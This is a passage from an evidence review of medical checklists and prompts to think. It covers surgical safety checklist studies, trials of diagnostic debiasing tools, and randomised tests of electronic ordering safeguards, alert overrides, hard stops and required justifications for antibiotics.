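| Fully completed | 0.23 |
| Partly completed | 1.16 |
| Not completed | 1.57 |

The bottom row shows that patients who went without the checklist after its introduction had markedly higher odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced. Neither group had the checklist, so its absence should not explain the difference. Teams probably skipped it for the patients in most danger, such as those who needed surgery at once. Leaving those patients out of the "fully completed" group makes that group look safer, whatever effect the checklist has.

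A hypothetical hospital shows how large the illusion can be. It performs 9,000 planned operations, with a 1% risk of death, and 1,000 emergency operations, with a 10% risk. The checklist has no effect, and teams complete it in 80% of planned operations and 20% of emergency operations.

| | Full checklist | Incomplete or none |
|---|---|---|
| Planned operations | 72 deaths in 7,200 (1%) | 18 deaths in 1,800 (1%) |
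| Emergencies | 20 deaths in 200 (10%) | 80 deaths in 800 (10%) |
| All operations | 92 deaths in 7,400 (1.2%) | 98 deaths in 2,600 (3.8%) |

In this example, the ineffective checklist appears to cut deaths by two-thirds. Analyzing emergencies and planned operations separately removes this apparent benefit, but real emergencies differ in severity, which hospital databases record poorly. A bad outcome can also cause an incomplete checklist, because a team whose patient is bleeding to death may never reach the sign-out. Good teams may also both complete checklists and operate better, so lower death rates could reflect their skill instead of the checklist.

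So large differences between checklist users and non-users deserve suspicion. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links checklist use at a Brazilian hospital to 62% lower mortality, and its title implies the link is causal. Figures in *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian facilities, imply that 17% of facilities using the list reported a death around surgery, compared with 43% of the others. That comparison doesn't adjust for how many patients each facility treated or how ill they were.

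Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues (2016) adjusted for patients' risks in an English study, *Surgical checklist implementation project*, and found that complications, but not deaths, were less common when teams completed all three parts of the checklist. This is more believable than a 62% fall in mortality, though the adjustment could not account for unrecorded risks. A stronger test would randomly assign teams to extra coaching and measure whether it improved both their use of the checklist and their patients' outcomes.

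### Trials that measured conduct and outcomes

In a simulator, every team can face the same emergency, so differences in how sick the patients are can't skew the comparison. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team managed half its crises with checklists and half from memory, in random order. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps from memory and 6% with a checklist.

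This is the clearest evidence that a checklist can change what people do. The checklist most plausibly worked as a memory aid, since the teams knew the treatments but were likely to forget some of them under stress. Crises are also rare enough that using it never becomes routine. But no patient was at risk, so the trial cannot show how many lives the extra steps would save.

*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the BetterBirth trial, which measured both staff conduct and patient survival in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers randomly assigned 60 of 120 birth facilities to a checklist programme with eight months of coaching. The trial enrolled more than 157,000 women. Observers at some of the facilities recorded whether staff carried out 18 essential practices.

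| | Coached facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Essential practices done, at 2 months | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| Essential practices done, at 12 months | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Mother or baby died, or mother had a severe complication | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Birth attendants did far more of what the list required, though the gap between the groups narrowed from 31 percentage points to 18 after the coaching ended. Mothers and babies fared no better. Observers saw the practices happen, so attendants weren't simply recording steps they had skipped, although they may have done more while someone watched. Perhaps the practices that improved don't prevent many deaths, or the ones that mattered most were among the more than a quarter still missing. Even an attendant who follows every step may have no surgeon to call when labour goes wrong.

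A trial in 118 Brazilian intensive-care units had a similar result (Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists, Goal Setting, and Clinician Prompting*). Staff in the intervention units went through a checklist and set goals on daily rounds, and someone later prompted the doctors about anything outstanding. Among the 6,761 patients in the randomised phase, 32.9% of those in the checklist units died, compared with 34.8% of those in the other units. After adjusting for differences between the units, the researchers found no benefit (odds ratio 1.02).

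Doctors did use gentler ventilator settings and less heavy sedation, and staff rated teamwork more highly. Six of 20 secondary measures improved, where chance alone would typically produce about one. The main weakness is that the mortality estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from an 18% fall in the odds of death to a 26% rise.

The death rate can also stay almost the same even when a pause makes teams think. Suppose better discussion uncovers a serious error in one operation in 500, and one in 20 of those errors would have killed the patient. The discussion would then save one life in every 10,000 operations. In Ontario, that would have lowered the death rate from 0.71% to 0.70%, and a trial would need about 11 million operations in each group to detect the difference reliably.

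### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Reviews have not resolved the dispute, because they mostly pool the same kinds of study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* is a review of 25 studies whose title states its conclusion. It includes a survey of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, which found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries.

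*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026), a narrative review, still links checklists to fewer complications and deaths. Neither provides the randomised evidence on mortality that Urbach and colleagues asked for in 2014. The evidence that checklists reduce complications is fairly good, particularly where they come with training or where basic steps were often missing, but the evidence that a checklist by itself halves deaths is poor.

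A decisive trial comparing the checklist with no checklist is now hard to run, because few hospitals would agree to give the list up. Haynes and Gawande cite pooled international studies in which teams were using it in 75% of operations by 2019. Researchers can still randomise how teams use it. A good first test would be the shared leadership and wall posters that raised engagement in Auckland. Observers would score the conversation, and separate staff who did not know which theatres had changed would count the complications.

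## Reasoning experiments: do prompts to think improve judgement?

Hospital trials change many things at once and measure deaths, which are only an indirect sign of how people think. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same problem, change only the prompt, and mark the answers. Psychologists did this with opinions about the death penalty long before anyone tried it with diagnoses.

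### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suspected that people misjudge evidence because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs, and tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, with opposite results. People in this position tend to find fault with the unwelcome study, accept the welcome one and end up more convinced than before. Some participants received no special instruction, and others were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. A third group were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

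The specific question corrected the bias much better than the appeal to fairness. In the second experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, such as that the person was an extravert. People usually look for evidence that would confirm the impression. Materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility again worked better than a request to be fair.

People told to "be fair" probably think they already are, and the instruction doesn't tell them what to do differently. Asking how they would have judged the opposite result gives them a comparison to make. For example, a reader who has just dismissed a study because it compared two very different states has to decide whether that flaw would have mattered if the study had supported their own side.

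Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer explain a similar result in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). They think a suggested number, or anchor, influences people by bringing to mind facts that fit it, and that listing reasons why the number is wrong brings other facts to mind. In one of their studies, experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it, though it still had some effect. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Hirt and Markman in which considering any other outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite.

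These experiments measured bias, but a person can weigh evidence fairly and still reach the wrong answer. Diagnosis is a stricter test because experts can mark the answers right or wrong.

### The SLOW trial

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, combined the opposite question with three others under the mnemonic SLOW. In AHRQ's summary, doctors ask themselves whether they are sure and why (S), what is lacking in the data and whether it all links together (L), what would follow if the opposite were true (O), and what the worst case is and what else the illness could be (W).

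Doctors and medical students in Britain, Ireland and North America solved ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The software randomly assigned half the participants to complete an on-screen SLOW checklist after each case before they could go on. The other half had no checklist. Everyone could see a timer counting up, meant to create some pressure.

The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group 1,359, but this difference was not significant either.

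O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 other doctors and students at an Edinburgh hospital to think aloud while solving the cases, most of them with the tool. They liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. Some went back to the start of a case and reconsidered what kind of problem it was.

The timings suggest one reason for the mismatch. The SLOW group spent only about 11 seconds longer on each case, although it had four prompts to answer. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts. Times varied so much between people that the true difference could be as large as half a minute per case, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. The interviewees could hardly click through, because a researcher who had known some of them for years was listening. Thinking aloud may also have slowed them down, with or without SLOW.

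The trial may also have missed a benefit, because it scored only whether answers were right. Interviewees rarely changed their diagnosis after using SLOW, but many who had made errors planned more safely in case they were wrong.

The study's main weakness is that its analysis covers only 76 of the roughly 300 people who signed up. Most of the others quit after a question or two, and some gave nonsense answers. The people who stayed were probably more patient than most, and because one version of the task was more tedious, the two groups may have kept different kinds of people.

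The sample was smaller than the 168 participants the researchers had wanted, which would have been enough to detect an improvement of one case in ten. Still, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 cases worse with SLOW to 0.45 cases better, so an improvement that large is very unlikely among the people who finished, though a smaller one remains possible.

Some of the cases were also too hard to reveal much. Only one participant solved the base-rate case, which tested whether people consider how common a disease is. A prompt to look again doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of the disease.

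The same problem affects the prompt to consider the opposite. Participants in the death penalty experiment had all the information they needed on the page, and only had to apply the same standard to both studies. But pneumonia has no opposite, so a doctor who asks "what if I'm wrong?" has to know which other illnesses could produce the same cough and X-ray.

### Teaching students to catch their own biases

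SLOW showed its prompts on a screen, whereas Croskerry's cognitive forcing strategies were rules for doctors to remember. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether medical students could learn such rules in a 90-minute seminar. The seminar covered two biases. One is the tendency to stop searching after finding one problem, such as a broken bone, and so miss a second. The other, availability bias, is the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind.

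The researchers compared 145 students who took the seminar with 46 who had that time for private study instead. More than three weeks later, all took an exam that included six test cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, two had only one, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one.

| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
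| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences is significant. Students in both groups added a second diagnosis at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they showed no sign of telling the two cases apart. The seminar group did slightly better on both measures, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. It was not randomised, and the two groups came from different school years.

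Hartigan and colleagues describe mixed results from other training. In a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals who learned about thinking errors made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. A workshop for family medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) did not improve their ability to recognise their own risk of bias in the clinic. Jenkins's training may have worked because the participants were already professionals and it focused on one diagnosis.

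### Structured reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed a more demanding exercise. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis and rereads the case. They then list the findings that support the diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that should be present but are missing. After doing the same for each alternative, the doctor ranks all the diagnoses and gives a final answer. This takes much more work than ticking "considered alternatives", because every entry has to come from the case.

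According to Hartigan and colleagues, this kind of reflection counteracted availability bias in one of Mamede's experiments with residents. The review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports what seem to be that experiment's results as odds ratios of 2.03 and 2.31, which would mean that reflection doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. These numbers are more likely to be average test scores, because the interval around the first, 1.49 to 2.57, is symmetric, as expected for an average. The interval for an odds ratio normally extends further above the estimate than below it.

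*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed the field and found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently helped. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), a later experiment by two of the same researchers, found no benefit from guided reflection. It gave four cases to 186 students. One group wrote down their first impressions, and the other groups completed a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

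| | First impression correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the table | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | – | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

Reflection helped the students think of more possible diagnoses. They wrote down the correct one in about seven cases out of ten, partly because they had more guesses, but often chose a different one as their final answer. When they changed their minds, they corrected 30 errors and replaced 40 correct answers with wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

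Experienced doctors may benefit more from the exercise. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, both kidney specialists and residents training in the field diagnosed better when they analysed their first ideas. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment in which conscious deliberation helped residents with complex cases but made students less accurate.

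### Giving people the possible answers

If people lack the knowledge to answer a general question, a checklist could supply some of it. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests. Some only had to give a diagnosis. Others had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and some of these also received a list of 17 possible causes. The list contained the correct diagnosis for half of their cases, and the researchers warned them that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

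| | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Same, with a list that omits the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Same, with a list that includes it | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

Only the list that included the correct diagnosis improved accuracy significantly. It did not change how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were, so it probably helped by showing them the answer.

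The list without the correct diagnosis made students more confident and 81 seconds slower, but no more accurate. The SLOW interviews suggested that doctors can feel more thoughtful without becoming more accurate, but the interviewees were not the trial participants. The Berlin study measured confidence and accuracy in the same students. Researchers have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among people who use AI advice. If a hospital asked its doctors whether such a list was useful, they might therefore say yes even if it had not helped.

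Kämmer and colleagues point out that no list can include every diagnosis, and they question whether lists are worth using. In their data, a complete list raised accuracy by 26 percentage points and an incomplete one lowered it by 6, though the drop may have been due to chance. But at those rates, a list would improve accuracy overall if it contained the correct diagnosis in more than about one case in five. This estimate ignores the extra time and the risk that a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis will stop looking.

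Studies that compare general lists with specific ones have produced mixed results. AHRQ describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a list of possible diagnoses helped medical students with difficult cases, but a general debiasing list did not. In easy cases, checklists made the students less accurate, perhaps because they talked themselves out of good first answers. In several studies, Sibbald and colleagues found that a checklist of features to examine reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. When they later compared this checklist with a debiasing list and with no list, neither list improved accuracy overall.

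### Missing knowledge, ignored prompts or small studies

Hartigan and colleagues cite an experiment by Norman in which residents who were encouraged to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In Berlin, students spent longer on the cases they got wrong (3 minutes 50 seconds on average) than on those they got right (3 minutes 14 seconds). Neither result supports the assumption behind many prompts to think, that doctors make mistakes because they hurry and would do better with more time.

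An experiment in Rotterdam separates knowledge from speed more directly. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, first showed 62 medical residents cases of certain diseases, then asked them to diagnose patients with different diseases that looked similar. Afterwards they tested how well each resident knew the features that tell the diseases apart. Across four cases open to availability bias, residents who knew these features less well wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 times for those who knew them better. Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each case and had been in practice for about the same number of years.

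People who know more may differ in other ways, so it helps that a second experiment assigned the knowledge at random. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 91 Brazilian residents a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents compared similar diseases, listed the features that distinguish them, and checked their answers against experts' answers. A week later they saw a misleading case before diagnosing new patients, with no written reminder to think carefully.

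Residents scored 0.40 out of 1 when the misleading case resembled the diseases they had studied, and 0.24 when it resembled the other set. The exercise therefore protected them against the bias, but only for the diseases it covered. On cases without a misleading example beforehand, residents scored 0.41 for the diseases they had studied and 0.36 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the bias is hard to produce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* tried to induce it in residents and largely failed.

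O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that missing knowledge doesn't explain their result, because they designed the cases to need no advanced knowledge. They also found no difference in errors between junior and senior participants. But only seven of the participants they analysed were senior, and some cases needed statistical knowledge that doctors don't necessarily gain with experience.

The results are also partly explained by students not fully following the prompts. In Lambe and colleagues' experiment, students who had to give six alternatives gave three on average. But even the groups that did list alternatives as asked did not become significantly more accurate. Lambe's students who had to give two alternatives nearly always did, and the Berlin students who had to rank alternatives wrote down nearly four per case.

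The third possibility, that the studies are too small, has a good deal of support. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), Staal and colleagues pooled 29 controlled studies with 2,732 participants. After leaving out three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, they found a small improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). Student scores in Lambe and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so an effect of that size would be about 5 points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases.

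A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The SLOW trial analysed about 37 in each group, and the Berlin experiment had about 30. The pooled effect would have amounted to about 0.3 of a case in the SLOW trial, which is within that trial's confidence interval.

Staal and colleagues found no factor that predicted larger benefits. The pooled studies don't show that tools that supply knowledge clearly outperform general prompts, as they should if missing knowledge were the whole explanation. But these comparisons are imprecise because each draws on only some of the 29 studies. The direct experiments are better evidence that knowledge matters, but most involved students or residents reading prepared cases.

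A prepared case also leaves the doctor with less to do than a real patient would. It presents the relevant findings, and the experimenter decides when the doctor should stop and reflect. On a ward, the doctor has to notice which patient needs a second look. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a narrative review from 2026, takes a favourable view of diagnostic checklists, but *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that most studies of how clinicians think still take place in experiments or simulations.

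Hartigan and colleagues describe one result from practice, in which hospital doctors used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had been readmitted soon after discharge. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. They already knew how the cases they reviewed had turned out, so they may have learned as much from that feedback as from the tool's questions.

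## Clinical software: alerts, hard stops and required reasons

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs and tests on a computer, and the software can interrupt them as they decide. Researchers can randomly assign doctors to different versions of a required step, then count the errors in the logs. These trials use random assignment, as reasoning experiments do, but they involve real patients and, in some trials, hundreds of thousands of orders.

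### Retyping a patient's details or clicking to confirm them

A doctor can choose the right treatment and still order it for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens when doctors switch to a second patient's record to deal with an interruption, then place the next order without switching back. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that one study attributed over 80% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions. Unlike many of the students in the diagnosis experiments, these doctors have the knowledge they need, so a glance at the name on the screen should be enough to catch the mistake.

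Hospitals used to have little idea how often doctors placed orders for the wrong patient. Voluntary reports suggested about nine cases a year in an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues described a way to count these errors from the logs. Their computer query, called retract-and-reorder, finds orders that a doctor cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers checked 223 of these events and found that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that doctors at four hospitals had placed 5,246 such orders in 2009.

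They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering software and compared 901,776 ordering sessions.

| Required step | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no step (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Click once to confirm the name, gender and age on the screen | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opens | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

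Clicking reduced the odds of an event by 16%, and retyping reduced them by 40%. The reductions in identity errors were probably larger, because about a quarter of the events were not identity errors and an identity check would not prevent those. If 76 of every 100 events were identity errors and retyping prevented 40 of them, it prevented about half of the identity errors. By the same calculation, clicking prevented about a fifth.

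The measure captures near misses, which clinicians catch and correct before they reach the patient (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*), so it misses errors that clinicians don't notice. If retyping made doctors so sure of the patient's identity that they stopped noticing mistakes afterwards, the count would fall without any improvement in safety. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the logs could not show it.

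Retyping probably did better than clicking partly because the initials a doctor has to type vary from patient to patient. If a doctor types the intended patient's initials from memory with someone else's record open, the software can detect the mismatch. A doctor who looks up the initials has to read the name on the screen and may see that it is the wrong one. Garrod and colleagues mention clinicians who said a retyping step had made them notice the wrong patient before the alert appeared.

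Retyping also added 6.6 seconds to each session, and the delay may explain some of the benefit. Adelman and colleagues had no group that only waited 6.6 seconds, so their trial can't separate the effect of typing from the effect of the pause. Five New York emergency departments tried a step that made doctors wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is closer to the result for retyping than for a click, although it comes from a before-and-after comparison in different hospitals. The New York step took an hour and a half of doctors' time for each error it prevented.

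People can also retype details without checking them. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a Bronx emergency department that required doctors to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and blocked the order after repeated wrong entries. The entry box covered only about three-quarters of the screen, so doctors could see the open record's details behind it. Anyone who copied them would pass the test even with the wrong record open. Near misses still fell by 35%, from about six a week to four, but the trial period lasted only eight weeks and there was no control group.

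Some changes reduce these errors without adding a step or taking up the doctor's time. Newborns often share a temporary first name, such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson. When one intensive-care unit used the mother's first name instead (Wendysgirl Jackson, Brendagirl Johnson), the odds of a near miss fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. Weatherford and colleagues also cite two large studies in which wrong-patient orders were less common when the record displayed the patient's photograph. None of these studies was randomised.

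In 2016, US safety guidance recommended a stricter constraint, letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in wrong-patient orders. Clinicians said they got round the limit by borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders aloud, which creates new risks. Weatherford and colleagues describe revised guidance that drops the recommendation.

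### Why doctors override alerts

Drug alerts appear when an order breaks a rule, such as when the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that interacts with it. Doctors can usually override the alert and go ahead with the order. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years, and found that doctors overrode 95.2% of them.

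Many of the alerts were a nuisance. Four-fifths warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin could trigger several. On the wards, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The sample over-represented rare types of alert. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it would raise the figure to about 87%, though this estimate is based on small numbers.

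So a high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. A better sign is whether they treat important alerts differently from trivial ones, and in Riyadh they mostly didn't. They overrode 95% of duplicate-drug alerts and 91% of drug allergy alerts, although the pharmacists judged 14 of the 37 allergy overrides in their sample to be wrong. The useful warnings were hard to pick out because there were so few, with allergy alerts making up 0.3% of the total.

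*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined how such a response develops. When a hospital in Singapore introduced an alert asking whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, the researchers followed 1,152 doctors from their first exposure. The doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds for the first alert to 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth. They dismissed 13% of all alerts in under a second, too fast to read the text. Interns and senior specialists behaved similarly.

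Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score, H, and updated it after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, a doctor whose score starts at zero reaches 0.65 after dismissing ten alerts in a row. If the doctor responds to the next alert, the score falls to 0.59. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between doctors.

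This is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because H is a weighted average of past dismissals. The alert came back each time a doctor opened the same patient's record, so a doctor with a good reason to keep the catheter would have the same reason the next time, and would build up a high H even without a habit. But giving that reason once would have stopped the alert, and on average a doctor saw it eight times for the same patient. Eight dismissals at two or three seconds each probably take longer than one answer, so a doctor weighing the effort should have answered. That supports habit over the cost-benefit account, except for doctors who were leaving the decision to a colleague.

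Limiting interruptions may not stop doctors from overriding more alerts over time. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that doctors using a system designed to interrupt them as little as possible overrode 61.9% of alerts. The rate rose over 18 months, with a larger increase among doctors who received more alerts. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that appeared when doctors started checking a new patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. Overriding that alert reflects the hospital's workflow more than the doctor's attention.

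### What people write in reason fields

Hospitals often require doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert, which should make them think of one. In Riyadh, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, and the software then prompted them to type an explanation. For 38% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and for 43% "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed something in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those 13,461 entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

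A sensible reason for overriding an alert may be no more informative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared the reasons doctors gave with what they did next. It covered primary care practices in Boston whose hospitals had already removed many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate.

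The most common reason clinicians gave for overriding an alert was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the clinician had done the monitoring in only 43 (36%). In the other 78, the hospital had a record of a precaution that the patient never received. Some clinicians may have meant to monitor and forgotten, while others may have chosen the phrase because it was the quickest way past the alert.

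Clinicians also chose "other" and left the explanation blank in 80 overrides, but the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Judging clinicians' thinking by the reason field would therefore give too much credit to many who promised monitoring and too little to many who wrote nothing. These clinicians overrode the most alerts, so the percentages may not apply to their colleagues.

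Users of newer systems also often override alerts by promising to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared only 1,243 times. Users overrode it 60% of the time, mostly saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. They also typed 98 comments, often to explain that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that they disagreed with the recommendation. These comments are far more useful than "CCCC", perhaps because the alert was rarer and concerned a real clinical choice.

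### A stop that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

If people can type anything into a reason field, a hospital can make it harder to continue, but a small increase in effort may not be enough. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. Clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, but it did no better than an ordinary passive alert.

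In another trial, Strom's group tested an alert they called a "nearly hard stop". It was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. A clinician who still wanted both drugs usually had to phone the pharmacy. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to standard practice.

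Penn Medicine reports that clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm.

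The main result shows how much a barrier can control what people do, but it provides very little evidence about how they think. A dropped order counts as a success whether the clinician reconsidered the risk of bleeding, didn't want to phone the pharmacy, or gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. These figures can't show whether clinicians mainly dropped the dangerous orders.

The trade-off is easier to estimate. The hard-stop group received 194 alerts and gave the desired response to 111. At the control group's rate, that number would have been about 26, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more orders but caused four known delays. It was worth having if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have done as much harm as a delay. A hospital could improve this trade-off by exempting patients who clearly need both drugs.

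*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. Besides the four delays, it mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. An alert that is better at changing what clinicians prescribe does more harm when its rule is wrong for the patient.

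### Justifying an antibiotic in the patient's record

Another approach is to let clinicians continue but make their reason visible to colleagues. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Their trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and concerned infections such as colds and acute bronchitis, for which antibiotics don't help. The researchers randomised whole practices, so that colleagues in the same practice received the same treatment, and tested three interventions alone and in combination:

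- **Accountable justification:** clinicians who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record stated that they had given no justification. Cancelling the order removed the request.
- **Suggested alternatives:** a pop-up offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

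Researchers looked at prescribing again a year after the 18-month trial ended. Infection Control Today summarised this follow-up in *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). The follow-up estimates of the rates at the end of the trial differ slightly from the original ones, so the table gives both.

| Share of these visits with an antibiotic | Start of trial | End of trial | End of trial, as re-estimated | A year later |
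|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points in the control practices, which had none of the three interventions. Compared with that decline, it fell by 7 points more with accountable justification and 5 points more with peer comparison, and both differences were statistically significant. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

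As in England's Matching Michigan programme, the control group prevented a large overestimate. Without it, the estimated effect would have been 18 points instead of 7. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the interventions. All the clinicians had completed an educational module and knew they were in a study, and either could have changed their prescribing.

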